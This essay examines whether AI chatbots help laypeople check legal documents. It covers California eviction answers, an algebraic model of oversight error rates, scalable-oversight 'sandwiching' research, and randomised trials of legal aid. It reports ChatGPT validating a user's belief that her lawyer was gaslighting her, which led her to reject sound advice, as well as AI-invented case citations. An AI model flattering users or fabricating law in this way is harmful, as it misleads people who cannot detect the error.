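# Can AI assistance turn laypeople into adequate overseers of high-stakes legal decisions?

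## What it means for a layperson to oversee a legal decision

People with no legal training make many binding legal decisions. A tenant answers an eviction claim, a taxpayer signs a return, a worker accepts a settlement, and the law holds them to the document whether or not they understood it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, and legal products built on similar language models, now draft and explain such documents. About one in six people in the UK with a recent legal dispute had used a chatbot for help with it, according to a survey from the winter of 2025–26 reported in *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE. People who once had to write these documents themselves, or pay a lawyer to do it, now often have to judge AI-written ones.

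A layperson is someone with no legal training who must make or approve a legal decision. A layperson who conducts a court case without a lawyer is called a litigant in person, or "pro se" or "self-represented" in American courts. The overseer of a piece of legal work is the person who can accept, correct or reject it before it takes effect, and has usually been a lawyer. When a layperson without a lawyer uses a chatbot to draft legal work, the layperson becomes the overseer. It is an open question whether AI help lets laypeople catch the errors that matter or mostly makes them more confident.

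### An eviction answer in California

A tenant facing an eviction case in Tulare County, California, has ten court days after receiving the papers in person to file a written answer, according to Tulare County Superior Court's *Unlawful Detainer (Eviction)* (2026), a packet of forms and instructions. Weekends and court holidays do not count towards the ten days, and a letter to the landlord or the court does not count as an answer. If the tenant files nothing, the landlord can ask for a default judgment, which a court enters when the defendant does not respond. The sheriff then serves a lock-out notice, and the lock-out follows about seven days later.

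The answer is a form with boxes, some of which are harder than they look. The tenant must choose between denying the landlord's claims in general and denying them paragraph by paragraph. Legal Services of Northern California's *Answer to Eviction (Unlawful Detainer) Instruction Packet* (2026), a legal aid guide, tells tenants to add up the sums the landlord claims and to use the general denial only if the total is $1,000 or less. A tenant who stopped paying because the home was dangerous can raise that as a defence, but only if the landlord's notice was for unpaid rent. Even a tenant who persuades the judge of this defence loses the case if they cannot pay the reduced rent the judge sets. At the end, the tenant signs a statement that everything in the answer is true. Staff at the court's self-help centre can explain the procedure, but they cannot fill in the form or give legal advice.

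Software has helped with such forms for years. The Tulare packet links to a guided interview, a program that asks fixed questions and fills in a legal form from the answers. AI products go further. Ezel's *File your eviction answer in 30 minutes, without a lawyer* offers one for $49 that lets tenants tell the story in their own words. The AI extracts the facts, fills in the form, suggests defences that tenants in similar situations commonly tick, and checks the result for blank fields and obvious slips. The customer still chooses the defences, and the company tells customers, "You are the filer." In May 2026 that sales page still gave the deadline as five court days, the rule before January 2025, although the company's page about the form, Ezel's *UD-105*, had the correct ten.

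The tenant has a finished form and must decide whether to file it. The tenant can easily check the address, the rent and what the landlord said about the broken heater, but does not know whether the AI picked the right kind of denial. The tenant is even less likely to notice that the AI left out a good defence, because nothing on the form would show that it is missing.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its output or use creates a risk. On their account, intervening requires both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to act. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that this job typically goes to experts in the field or people trained to spot AI failures, because it calls for expert judgment. Our tenant has the control, since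 nothing reaches the court without the tenant's signature, but may lack the understanding. Gaube and colleagues warn about an "illusion" of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to prevent it. The tenant's position is a variant of this, with full formal power but perhaps too little knowledge to use it. Courts do little to relax the tenant's responsibility. In *GPT, Esquire*, Pierga (2026) reports that in January 2026 a US federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, declined to punish a litigant without a lawyer over suspected AI-invented case law, but added that such litigants must still "shoulder responsibility" for accurate filings.

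### Drafts, decisions and lawyers

A layperson may have to check an official's decision or an opponent's claim, as well as an AI's draft or advice. Such decisions and claims can be wrong even after a court has approved them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an audit of 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment to companies that buy old debts. In 32% of the cases, the auditors found errors that should have forced the company to amend its papers before it got a judgment. Some of those companies would presumably have fixed the papers and won anyway, so 32% is not the share of cases with the wrong winner, but it is still a good reason for a defendant to read the claim closely.

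Laypeople may also want to check their own lawyer. JUSTICE found people doing this with chatbots, and one was unimpressed that a solicitor handling a property purchase had verified a building's height on Google Maps. Lawyers make mistakes, including with AI. MassLandlords' *Using AI Rental Forms Can Lead To Longer Evictions* reports that in March 2026 the Connecticut Supreme Court encountered AI-generated inaccuracies for the first time, in a law firm's papers in an eviction case.

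A layperson may also use AI to check the work of a lawyer or an official, and must then judge both the work and the AI's criticism of it. Pierga describes a case where this seems to have gone badly. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life and came to doubt the settlement. Her lawyer told her that she had signed away further claims and that the case could not be reopened. She gave ChatGPT the correspondence and asked whether the lawyer was gaslighting her, and it answered yes. She fired her lawyers and, with ChatGPT's help, filed 21 motions to revive the case. This account comes from Nippon's lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Dela Torre may see it differently. If it is accurate, she rejected sound advice because of a faulty check.

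### Errors that change the result

A consequential error is a mistake that changes the legal result. A repairable error is one of style or form that someone can put right later without lasting harm. Misspelled names are mostly of the repairable kind. The legal aid guide for California tenants tells them to copy the names on the court papers exactly, even where the landlord has got them wrong, so an AI that helpfully corrected the spelling would be making a mistake. But the case number still connects the answer to the case, and the tenant can file a corrected page. (Naming the wrong company as the party to a lawsuit is a more serious matter.)

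A late answer can be either kind, depending on what the landlord does. California Courts' *Ask for a default judgment* tells landlords that a tenant may still answer after the deadline, until the landlord asks the court for a default. After the court enters the default, the tenant can no longer answer. The tenant can then ask the court to set the judgment aside, but only once and within six months, according to California Courts' *Ask for a set aside after an eviction judgment*. That page lists an answer accidentally filed a day late as an example of a case that might qualify. Forgetting about the lawsuit or being too busy or too poor to hire a lawyer does not qualify, according to Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Motion to Set Aside (Relief from Default Judgment)*.

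The direction of a mistake also matters. A tenant who believes the old five-day deadline still applies will probably just hurry, but on day six the same belief could lead them to give up because they think it is too late. Overestimating the time allowed would be worse. Defendants in ordinary California civil cases usually have 30 days to respond, according to Sacramento Superior Court, and if a chatbot applied this general rule to an eviction, the tenant could lose their home.

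A small procedural choice can decide a case. In the UK Supreme Court's *Barton v Wright Hassall LLP* (2018), a litigant representing himself emailed his claim form to the defendant's solicitors without checking whether they accepted service by email, which they did not. Lorriman's *Validating service retrospectively under the CPR* explains that he sent it the day before it expired. By the time the solicitors objected, about two weeks later, the form had lapsed and a fresh claim would have been out of time. The court refused to save the claim and applied no special rule for people without lawyers. A layperson checking the document for mistakes would have found nothing wrong, because it was the right document, sent to the right people, and the mistake was in how it was served.

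A layperson could make a similar mistake with an old debt. Collectors have a limited number of years to sue and win, after which the debt is "time-barred". But in some US states debtors lose this protection unless they raise the age of the debt in court, and in some states a payment or written acknowledgement can restart the time limit, according to the *Debt Collection FAQ* from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. A polite, well-written letter that admits the debt and offers $20 a month could therefore do more harm than a clumsy one that says the debt is too old.

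The most noticeable errors in a legal case often don't decide it. In 2024 the Colorado Court of Appeals ruled against a tenant, Al-Hamim, whose brief cited many cases that an AI had invented. The court warned that it might punish anyone who did this in future. But the Colorado Bar Association's summary, *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone, LLC*, shows that the appeal failed because the tenant had never alleged facts that supported a valid claim. A program that removed every fake citation would not have changed the judgment.

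### Adequate compared with what

Whether a layperson with AI help is an adequate overseer depends on the baseline. Three baselines are reasonable: the layperson with no help, a competent lawyer, and the AI with nobody checking it.

For people who cannot afford a lawyer, the most important comparison is between AI assistance and no help. Most success stories also rest on this comparison. Tangermann's *Woman Wins Court Case by Using ChatGPT as a Lawyer* reports that Lynn White, a Californian tenant, lost a jury trial over an eviction, then used ChatGPT and the AI search tool Perplexity to get the result overturned. White told reporters that winning would have been impossible without AI, and that may well be true. But we cannot tell from this story whether White caught any of the AI's mistakes, or whether filing everything as the AI wrote it would have worked equally well.

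Even comparing chatbot help with no help is hard to do fairly, because people who use chatbots differ from people who do not. Chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey used 3.7 sources of help on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and were less likely to have consulted a solicitor. If they did better or worse in their disputes, the chatbot might not be the reason. A randomised trial addresses this by assigning help by chance, so researchers can attribute later differences to the help.

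Comparison with a lawyer sets a higher standard, though the Connecticut case shows that it is not a perfect one. It is the right test if AI is meant to replace legal representation, but failing it may not matter much for a tenant who would not have had a lawyer anyway.

Comparing the assisted person with the AI alone tests whether the person's judgment adds anything. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that developers build many AI systems to do better than human experts, yet the same imperfect humans end up supervising them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, argue that any method of oversight should have to beat simply deferring to the model. In one of their experiments, which used two-choice questions on subjects including contract and evidence law, people were right 55% of the time unaided and 71% after talking to a model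 that scored 75% alone. Gaube and colleagues reserve the word "synergy" for the most demanding case, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

### The arithmetic of checking

Results can improve even when oversight adds nothing, as a little algebra shows. Suppose an AI drafts many documents, and let *e* be the share that contain a consequential error. The overseer's detection rate *d*, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of faulty drafts that the overseer rejects or corrects. The false alarm rate *f* is the share of sound drafts that the overseer rejects. The replacements for rejected drafts have an error rate *r*.

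An error can then reach the court by three routes. The overseer may let a faulty draft through, which happens in a share *e*(1 − *d*) of cases. This is overreliance, the acceptance of a machine's advice when it is wrong. Or the overseer may reject a faulty draft and replace it with something that is also faulty, or reject a sound draft and replace it with something faulty. Adding these up gives:

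final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + *e*·*d*·*r* + (1 − *e*)·*f*·*r*

The AI alone has an error rate of *e*. Subtracting one from the other shows that the overseer improves on the AI only if

*e*·*d*·(1 − *r*) > (1 − *e*)·*f*·*r*

On the left are the errors that the overseer removes for good, and on the right the ones that the overseer introduces.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI makes a consequential error in 10% of its drafts, and a layperson working alone makes one in 30% of theirs. The layperson rejects 5% of the faulty drafts and 5% of the sound ones, and writes a replacement each time. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound, so the layperson rejects 5 faulty drafts and 45 sound ones. Of the 50 replacements, 30%, or 15, are wrong. Together with the 95 faulty drafts the layperson accepted, that makes 110 errors, or 11%.

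With the AI's help, the layperson's error rate falls from 30% to 11%. That is still worse than a lawyer who errs in, say, 5% of cases, and slightly worse than the 10% the AI would have managed with nobody checking. To reduce errors below the AI's 10%, the layperson would have to catch more than about 19% of the faulty drafts. By catching only 5%, the layperson rejects good and bad drafts at the same rate. This is the same as rejecting drafts at random, which helps only if the replacements are better than the AI's drafts.

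Changing one number at a time shows what the result depends on. All the figures are again invented.

| Change | Final error rate | Detection rate needed to beat the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 19% |
| The layperson catches half of the faulty drafts (*d* = 50%) | 7.9% | 19% |
| A lawyer redoes the rejected drafts (*r* = 5%) | 9.8% | 2.4% |
| The AI errs in only 2% of drafts (*e* = 2%) | 3.4% | More than 100%, so impossible |

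What happens after a layperson rejects a draft matters about as much as whether they can spot errors. A tenant who takes a doubtful draft to legal aid can do some good even with quite poor detection, because the replacement is reliable. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more sound drafts to spoil, and at some point, as in the last row, a 5% false alarm rate does more harm than even perfect detection could offset. When the original work is poor, even weak detection can help. If *e* were 32%, the share of faulty papers in the Los Angeles audit, and the other numbers were unchanged, checking would do more good than harm even if the layperson caught only 5% of the errors.

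The formula simplifies by using a single *r* for every replacement. A problem the AI gets wrong may be unusual enough that the layperson would get it wrong too, in which case checking is less useful than the formula suggests. But a tenant who only fixes a wrong date keeps the rest of the draft, so the replacement may be far better than anything the tenant could write from scratch. The formula also treats all consequential errors as equally bad, when one may cost the tenant $200 and another may lead to the loss of their home.

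Overseers do not know their own detection rate, so their confidence matters. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who feels 80% sure is right about 80% of the time. A tenant who cannot find the errors may ask for help if they realize they cannot, but will file if they feel sure.

### Sandwiching

AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for the same problem of how people can supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are at a task. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed practising on existing models by "sandwiching" a model between people who are worse than it at a task and people who are better, then looking for ways to help the weaker group reach the stronger group's judgments. In one of Cotra's examples, people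 who cannot code try to get a model to write software as good as expert engineers would get from it. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned this into an experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They ran a first, simplified version, in which people with a chatbot beat both the chatbot and their own unaided scores on multiple-choice questions. In the full design, the non-experts may use any help the model can give them, but the experts only grade the result at the end, because the researchers want methods that will still work when no human expert is good enough to consult. In a legal version, the layperson is at the bottom, the AI in the middle and a competent lawyer at the top. The Tulare tenant is already in the non-expert's position, except that a judge evaluates the result and the decision is final.

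## Four views of what AI assistance can do for laypeople

Lawyers, judges and academics disagree about whether a chatbot makes a tenant better off or only makes the tenant feel better off. *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson's paper about self-representation in American federal courts, sorts writers on legal technology into optimists and sceptics. Optimists expect cheaper drafting to open the courts to more people. Sceptics doubt that polishing a document wins many cases. There are two other views. Some people think the benefit depends on what the layperson has to check, and others think the layperson should not be the one checking. Many writers hold more than one of these views.

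### Assistance is enough, or soon will be

The optimists start from the fact that most people with a legal problem have no lawyer. In *Systems vs. Mindsets*, an American Arbitration Association podcast transcript, Richard Susskind, a British scholar who has worked on AI and law since the 1980s, distinguishes "poorly met" from "unmet" legal need. People whose lawyers are slow or expensive have a poorly met need, and Susskind accepts that replacing those lawyers with a machine requires some justification. People with no lawyer at all have an unmet need, and for them AI is "way better than the nothing they have just now". He then qualifies this, saying that not just anything is better than nothing, but that systems that "soon will certainly be better than nothing" are emerging. Whether they are already better than nothing matters to a tenant with ten days to answer.

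Companies and reform groups also compare AI with having no help at all. Sonja Ebron, who runs the legal software company Courtroom5, argues that people who cannot afford a lawyer often have no alternative to a well-designed tool. Her argument appears in *Regulating AI in Legal Services*, published by IAALS, a reform institute at the University of Denver. Thomson Reuters, which also sells legal software, wants courts to acknowledge that most people are choosing "between an AI tool and nothing". Demetrios Karis, a design instructor at Bentley University, makes the case most forcefully. In Thomson Reuters Institute's *Scaling Justice* (2026), he likens withholding AI from litigants to withholding a life-saving medicine because of its side effects, and adds, "Doing nothing is not a neutral choice." But we know that a medicine saves lives because someone ran trials before doctors prescribed it.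 Karis's analogy assumes that AI benefits litigants, which the sceptics dispute.

Some judges are hopeful too. Lord Briggs of the UK Supreme Court has experimented with free legal advice from AI. In *AI and Civil Justice*, Briggs (2026) says that a person with reasonable computer skills can type out a grievance as it comes to mind and get back passable particulars of claim, the document that sets out a claimant's case. A lawyer might draft it better, but it will get the person "through the court door". In New York, Chief Magistrate Judge Vera Scanlon has seen "better pleadings" from people without lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. Both judges are describing help with starting a case, which is some way short of winning it but still a real gain for someone who would otherwise have given up.

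The optimists also expect the remaining errors to go away. Briggs thinks further development will eliminate invented cases and other mistakes. Susskind calls it "technological myopia" to judge AI's long-term potential by its present faults, and expects entirely reliable systems by 2030. Such hopes predate chatbots. McGinnis and Pearce predicted in *The Great Disruption* (2014) that machine intelligence would erode lawyers' monopoly and make legal services more transparent and affordable. Bibas and Barton called for more technology and fewer lawyers in *Rebooting Justice* (2017). Five days after ChatGPT's release, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, used it to write most of *The Implications of ChatGPT for Legal Services and Society* (2022) in about an hour. He suggested that ChatGPT might change the legal industry more than the internet had, although his abstract, written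 without ChatGPT, also warned of "excessive reliance".

If these forecasts are right, it hardly matters whether laypeople are good overseers. The optimists are counting on a fall in *e*, which in the previous section's formula is the share of AI drafts with a consequential error. When *e* is close to zero, even a person who catches no errors will rarely file a faulty document.

Optimists tend to want looser rules on who may give legal help. American states forbid the "unauthorized practice of law" by people without a licence, and companies worry that a chatbot's advice might count. A white paper from the National Center for State Courts lists the option of protecting little more than the title of lawyer, which would let companies help consumers outside the courtroom if they did not pose as attorneys. IAALS reports that Colorado's attorney regulator adopted a policy in September 2025 that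 shields developers of legal-help tools from prosecution.

But deregulation may not be enough. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology lists the adversarial nature of legal work and the need for human involvement as two other bottlenecks. If a tenant uses a chatbot to write a better answer, the landlord may use one to write a better reply. Courts also have to process whatever people file. Judge Bailey, quoted in Thomson Reuters' *The tool isn't the problem*, sees AI as the first chance in a lifetime to improve access to justice at scale, but expects demand on courts to grow with it.

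### Assistance gives false security

The sceptics' main argument is that people need legal knowledge to judge legal advice, and that they asked the chatbot because they lacked that knowledge. If a tenant asks which defences apply to a dangerous home and the chatbot gives a wrong answer in fluent legal English, the tenant has little besides that fluency to judge it by.

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit users who took legal advice from AI, explains why this problem seldom arises with a lawyer. A client does not have to work out whether a lawyer's advice is sound, because the lawyer has a licence, owes ethical duties and may have to pay damages for a mistake. A chatbot produces text that looks like a lawyer's but does not answer for it, so the burden of checking falls on "those least equipped to bear it".

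Owens and colleagues also argue that a more accurate model would not solve the problem, because people would still base their trust on the advice's form. This seems right about why people believe chatbots, but it is less convincing as a practical objection, since people who trust a very reliable adviser for bad reasons still get good advice most of the time. The danger would be greatest if a model were accurate enough that users stopped checking its advice, but still made enough mistakes that some of them lost their homes.

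In CBA National's *AI blindness in the courtroom*, Steven Hinkley, a judge in Alberta, compares litigants who use chatbots with the "Google lawyers" of a decade ago, who searched for the law and tried to apply it themselves. They often did it badly, but they knew they were still working it out. Chatbot users arrive with a conclusion and do not know how to reach it themselves. Hinkley finds that their confidence keeps them from listening, and that even when they lose that confidence, they often cannot follow the correction. If that is typical, warning people that the AI may be wrong will not help much, because they still cannot tell what is wrong or how to fix it.

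Hinkley acknowledges, "I do not have numbers, but I have a pattern I watch for." A judge also sees a skewed sample, because people who drop a hopeless claim on a chatbot's advice, or settle a good one with its help, never reach the courtroom.

Invented cases are the best-known hazard, but a careful person can look them up. Griffin, Laskowski and Thumma (2024), in *How to harness AI for justice*, describe a less obvious one. They asked a prototype legal chatbot whether a school could keep a student's article out of a school publication. It cited the First Amendment, when the better source was the Supreme Court decision on the question. Checking that the cited source exists would not have revealed this problem. Scanlon, the New York judge who saw better pleadings, also read a brief that "seemed to make a lot of sense" until it turned out to cite cases that did not exist. The litigant who filed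 it probably had little chance of spotting the problem if a federal judge found the brief persuasive at first.

Omissions are harder still to notice. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI Tools, Self-Represented Litigants, and the Future of Access to Justice*, a report of a webinar for American courts, points out that chatbot users often cannot see what information is missing. The speakers thought AI was "probably" better than Reddit or a well-meaning relative. But people usually know that the relative is not a lawyer, and the speakers worried that bad information sounds more authoritative from a chatbot.

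In *Through the AI-Looking Glass and What Consumers Find There*, Chase and Harden (2025) add that people in the middle of a legal problem are less likely to evaluate what they read. They write that lawyers know to check their sources but "the average consumer is not so discerning", though they concede in a footnote that many lawyers have also failed to check.

Sceptics reply to the "better than nothing" argument that some help is worse than nothing. Simshaw (2022), in *Access to A.I. Justice*, argues that people who lack both legal and technical knowledge may not detect the harm, and that reformers have settled for "something is better than nothing" for too long. False confidence may also keep people away from legal aid. Simshaw adds that an inflated belief in AI could lead society to abandon traditional legal aid, in which case AI would have partly caused the lack of help that optimists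 compare it with.

Few of these writers want to keep AI from the public. Chase and Harden propose that sellers disclose which model they use, publish a disclaimer and a data deletion policy, and submit to expert review. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, takes a similar position in *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*. It sees promise in the tools but finds that basic consumer safeguards are largely absent.

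### It depends on what the layperson has to check

On the third view, laypeople can oversee AI when the question is narrow and they can see the evidence for the answer, as with the rent on the Tulare tenant's form, but they cannot judge open-ended advice.

This view is more often a working assumption among people who build legal tools than a stated theory. Simshaw comes close to stating it, despite worries about inferior AI for the poor. Simshaw argues that how far people should rely on AI depends on the consumer, the legal issue and the process. For example, an AI tool that suits one person's form may be quite wrong for another person's dispute.

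Guided interviews show how narrowing a task can help. Experts decide in advance which facts matter and what legal consequence follows from each answer. Users supply the facts, which they know better than anyone. Building such a system can take a great deal of work. Susskind helped to develop an early one, essentially a decision tree with over two million paths. Courts and legal organisations now offer chatbots with similar limits. The webinar report mentions LIA in North Carolina, Beagle Plus in British Columbia and a chatbot in Alaska that deals only with probate, the legal process for a dead person's estate. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini do not have a particular court's rules built in.

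A narrow tool helps only people who have found the right one. Chase and Harden imagine a couple, Sarah and John, who have children and agree on the terms of their divorce. Sarah searches for "divorce agreement" and clicks on an AI drafting service. The couple need a marital settlement agreement and a parenting plan, but Sarah doesn't know that they need two documents or what they are called. Even if the software drafted a perfect settlement agreement, they would still lack a parenting plan, and Sarah could check every line without discovering this. Susskind hopes that AI will also help people identify what they need. In Legal Futures' *Susskind*, he predicts that the breakthrough will come from systems that question people methodically to work out what kind of problem they have.

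Some questions are less narrow than they look. The webinar report warns that divisions of the same courthouse may handle identical filings differently, so a person who checks a form against the official instructions could still get it wrong. A layperson making a strategic decision may have nothing to check it against. A tenant deciding whether to accept a landlord's offer needs to know how a judge is likely to see the case and how badly the landlord wants to avoid a trial. Simshaw quotes other scholars' warning that an app will not equip people to take the aggressive steps against an opponent that lawyers learn to take through years of practice.

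Bibas and Barton would instead sort cases by how simple and serious they are. In The Regulatory Review's *Simpler Justice* (2018), they propose letting computers resolve some of the easiest disputes and concentrating lawyers on felonies and other complex, high-stakes cases. Sorting by stakes can give a different answer from sorting by how easily a layperson can check the work. An eviction, for example, may involve simple facts and a short form, but the tenant can lose a home.

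### Courts should do the checking

The fourth group think the debate should start with court procedures rather than chatbots. In Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*, Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom blames much of the problem on court procedures "built by lawyers for lawyers". If a form is so confusing that people need AI to fill it in, the court could write a better form. Margaret Hagan, who directs Stanford's Legal Design Lab, wants courts to design such changes around the people who use them.

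Bibas and Barton, who are optimistic about technology, also belong in this group. They want courts to assume that people will come without a lawyer, and to simplify the rules of evidence and procedure to suit them. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Legal System and Its Reform* (2018), they also want court clerks to "actively advise litigants". That would be a large change for places like Tulare County, where self-help staff may not give legal advice.

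The case for this view is clearest when the defendant never responds. A chatbot cannot help a defendant who has not opened the claimant's papers, and nobody else on the defendant's side is checking them. The court also has the papers and can refuse to enter judgment if they are defective. Engstrom and Hagan's colleagues are testing an AI tool that helps court staff find such defects. In the formula, a court official would be a second overseer, presumably with a higher detection rate than the defendant.

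A judge can see that a landlord's notice has the wrong date, but won't know about a broken heater unless the tenant mentions it. A judge who suggests a defence to the tenant may also look biased to the landlord. In The Regulatory Review (2018), Fern Fisher of Hofstra University's law school agrees that the adversarial system fails millions of people without lawyers, but rejects reforms that provide tools without also assuring fair outcomes. A simpler eviction procedure, for example, could just make tenants lose faster.

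The practical objections concern money and time. Briggs expects AI to bring a "tsunami" of small claims, because it can draft a claim in seconds while court staff and judges need far longer just to read it. Since taxpayers are unlikely to fund many more judges, Briggs expects courts to use AI to keep up, but thinks the public should settle whether AI should decide cases. Hinkley asks judges to slow down and explain the law to litigants whom AI has misled, but admits that the system has no spare capacity for this.

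Reform can also take longer than tenants can wait. Briggs recommended a committee to write rules for online courts in 2016. Parliament legislated for the committee in 2022, but by May 2026 the committee had not issued any final rules. Griffin and colleagues, who hope that AI might help simplify court rules, observe that such rules "never (or almost never) get shorter and simpler over time". Even if Engstrom is right about the cause, people with a deadline next week still have to decide whether to trust the chatbot.

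### Five points on which the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a person should be free to take with their own case. Much of it is about facts, but *AI and justice* (2026), from the Nuffield Foundation, a British research funder, concludes that the use of AI in the justice system is "materially outpacing" independent evidence about its effects on the public. The views differ on five factual questions, and the table shows what we would expect to find if each view were right.

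| Question | Assistance is enough | False security | Depends on the task | Courts should check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which errors decide cases? | Mostly missing, late or badly drafted papers, which AI can fix | Mostly errors of legal judgment, which good drafting hides | A mixture that varies with the type of case | Mostly traps in the procedure, and bad claims that courts approve unopposed |
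| Have chatbots changed results? | Yes, or they soon will: fewer defaults and more wins | More and better-looking filings, but no more wins and perhaps more losses | Gains in routine cases, few in complex ones | Little change until courts change, and longer queues |
| Do laypeople notice wrong advice? | Perhaps not, but there will be less of it | Rarely, and they stay confident | Often if they can see the evidence, rarely if the question is legal or strategic | Not reliably enough for the system to depend on it |
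| Does software that narrows the task make it safe? | It helps for now, but general models will catch up | Only in part, because people choose the wrong tool or misread the questions | Yes, for the tasks that its designers planned for | Only if the procedure underneath is simple too |
| Can assistance be designed for checking? | Yes, and better models will make better checkers | Hardly: explanations will mostly add to people's trust | Yes, where it directs people to evidence they can understand | Yes, but court staff will make better use of it |

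Court statistics alone cannot show which view is right. If litigants who use chatbots win no more often than before, the sceptics, the court reformers and, in complex cases, those who think the value of AI help depends on the task can all claim support. If they win more often, the optimists will be right that the help is useful, but the litigants may still have missed all the AI's mistakes. To find out whether laypeople can act as overseers, researchers have to give them advice known to be wrong and count how often they reject it.

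Some evidence bearing on these views also goes out of date faster than the rest. An optimist can fairly dismiss a study of an old model's error rate, because newer models make fewer mistakes. A study of whether people notice the mistakes is harder to dismiss, because people are not improving as quickly. But such studies may overestimate how well today's users catch errors, if the errors that better models still make are also the hardest to spot.

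## Why people without lawyers lose, and how far information helps

People file about 20 million civil cases in American state courts each year, and in roughly three-quarters of them at least one side has no lawyer (Stanford University, 2026). How much AI can help these people depends partly on why they lose. A decent chatbot could help many of them if most lose because they miss deadlines or leave parts of forms blank, but better paperwork will not change much if they bargain badly or cannot prove their story.

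Researchers were running trials of legal help long before chatbots existed, testing lawyers, clinics, postcards and a website that legal aid lawyers had helped to write. This help was presumably mostly accurate, so the trials give some idea of what people could gain from a chatbot that made no mistakes.

### Why comparing court records misleads

*Pleadings in a Pandemic* (Bernal, 2021) reports that tenants had a lawyer in only 128 of about 13,000 evictions in one year in Pima County, Arizona. Those 128 tenants were probably not typical. A legal aid office that cannot help everyone may choose the people with the best defences, and the tenants who reach the office are the ones who acted on the eviction notice. They might have done better than average even without a lawyer.

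An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 500 tenants have strong cases and win 60% of the time, another 500 have weak cases and win 20% of the time, and lawyers make no difference. If lawyers take 80 of the strong cases and 20 of the weak ones, their clients will win 52% of the time and everyone else about 39%. Someone reading the court records could wrongly conclude that lawyers raise a tenant's chance of winning by 13 percentage points. If lawyers instead take the weakest cases, the records can understate how much they help.

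Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012), in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs*, describe a trial of legal assistance for tenants facing eviction in Massachusetts. Staff at the legal aid organisation felt strongly that tenants who came back for more help did better than those who stayed away. The researchers did not check, because the comparison would have shown little about whether the extra help worked. Tenants who came back may have had more motivation, more skill with forms, or better facts for their case.

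Randomised trials avoid this problem, but some people offered a lawyer decline, and some in the comparison group find one elsewhere. Researchers therefore usually measure the effect of the offer by comparing everyone who got it with everyone who did not. To estimate the effect of having a lawyer, they divide that figure by the increase in the share of people who had one. If an offer cuts evictions by 10 percentage points and raises the share of tenants with lawyers by 50 points, the lawyers cut evictions by about 20 points (10 ÷ 0.5) among tenants who had one only because of the offer. This assumes that the offer affects evictions only by changing whether tenants have a lawyer.

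### What lawyers add

Degnan, Ferriss and colleagues (2021), in *Using random assignment to measure court accessibility for low-income divorce seekers*, randomly assigned 311 low-income people seeking a divorce in Philadelphia to get either access to a free lawyer or minimal help. Three years later, 46% of those given access to a lawyer had ended their marriages in the proper court, compared with 9% of the others. People seeking an uncontested divorce have to complete a series of documents and steps, without having to out-argue an opponent. This suggests there is a lot of room for software that gets people through the paperwork, although the minimal help in this trial was clearly not enough for most people.

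In an earlier trial, *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012), Greiner and Pattanayak randomised offers of help from Harvard law students among about 200 people in disputes over unemployment benefit. The offers, however, did not measurably raise people's chances of winning, and they slowed the cases down. Many people in the comparison group found a representative elsewhere, which would have narrowed any gap between the groups. The judges in these hearings also question witnesses themselves, so a claimant without a lawyer does not have to run the case alone.

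Studies of eviction cases have produced both kinds of result. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy ran two trials in Massachusetts, each with fewer than 200 households, comparing a full lawyer with limited help. Bernal recounts that in a District Court, about two-thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with one-third of those offered limited help. The researchers cautioned that the tenants in the trial may not have resembled others facing eviction in that court.

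Their other trial covered 184 households, and nine in ten of the cases that went to court ended up in a specialist Housing Court. Everyone first attended either a class on eviction law or a meeting with a legal aid lawyer. At the classes, tenants whose landlords had already sued got help filling in their answer and their requests for the landlord's evidence. Some households were then randomly chosen to be offered full representation by a lawyer. The rest could use a "lawyer for the day", who would negotiate for them at the courthouse but would not argue before the judge. Lawyers spent an average of 12.4 hours on each household in the first group and about 1.7 hours in the second. Greiner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in who kept their home, in the money at stake or in anything else they measured. The two groups' averages were close on almost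 every measure, but with so few cases the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

The Housing Court did some of a lawyer's work for everybody. Before almost any dispute reached the judge, a court employee called a housing specialist met with both sides, looked into the facts, suggested terms and predicted how the judge would rule. Only seven of the 137 cases that went to court had a hearing with evidence, so a lawyer had few chances to win an argument. The legal aid lawyers also did little to pick out the tenants who needed them most. The limited help may also have been good enough. Tenants filed answers in over 80% of the court cases, and only one tenant suffered a final judgment for failing to appear. We cannot tell how much the classes contributed to this, because the trial had no group without help.

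Greiner and colleagues point to the same pattern in an older pair of trials, reported by Stapleton and Teitelbaum in 1972, which offered lawyers to young people accused of offences in two American courts. In one court, the offer cut the share found delinquent from 56% to 40%. In the other, which was informal and dominated by the judges, it made no discernible difference, because the judges discouraged lawyers from insisting on their clients' rights. Lawyers seem to help most where the procedure relies on the parties to press their own cases. If the same is true of AI, a chatbot that helps tenants in one courthouse may not help those in another.

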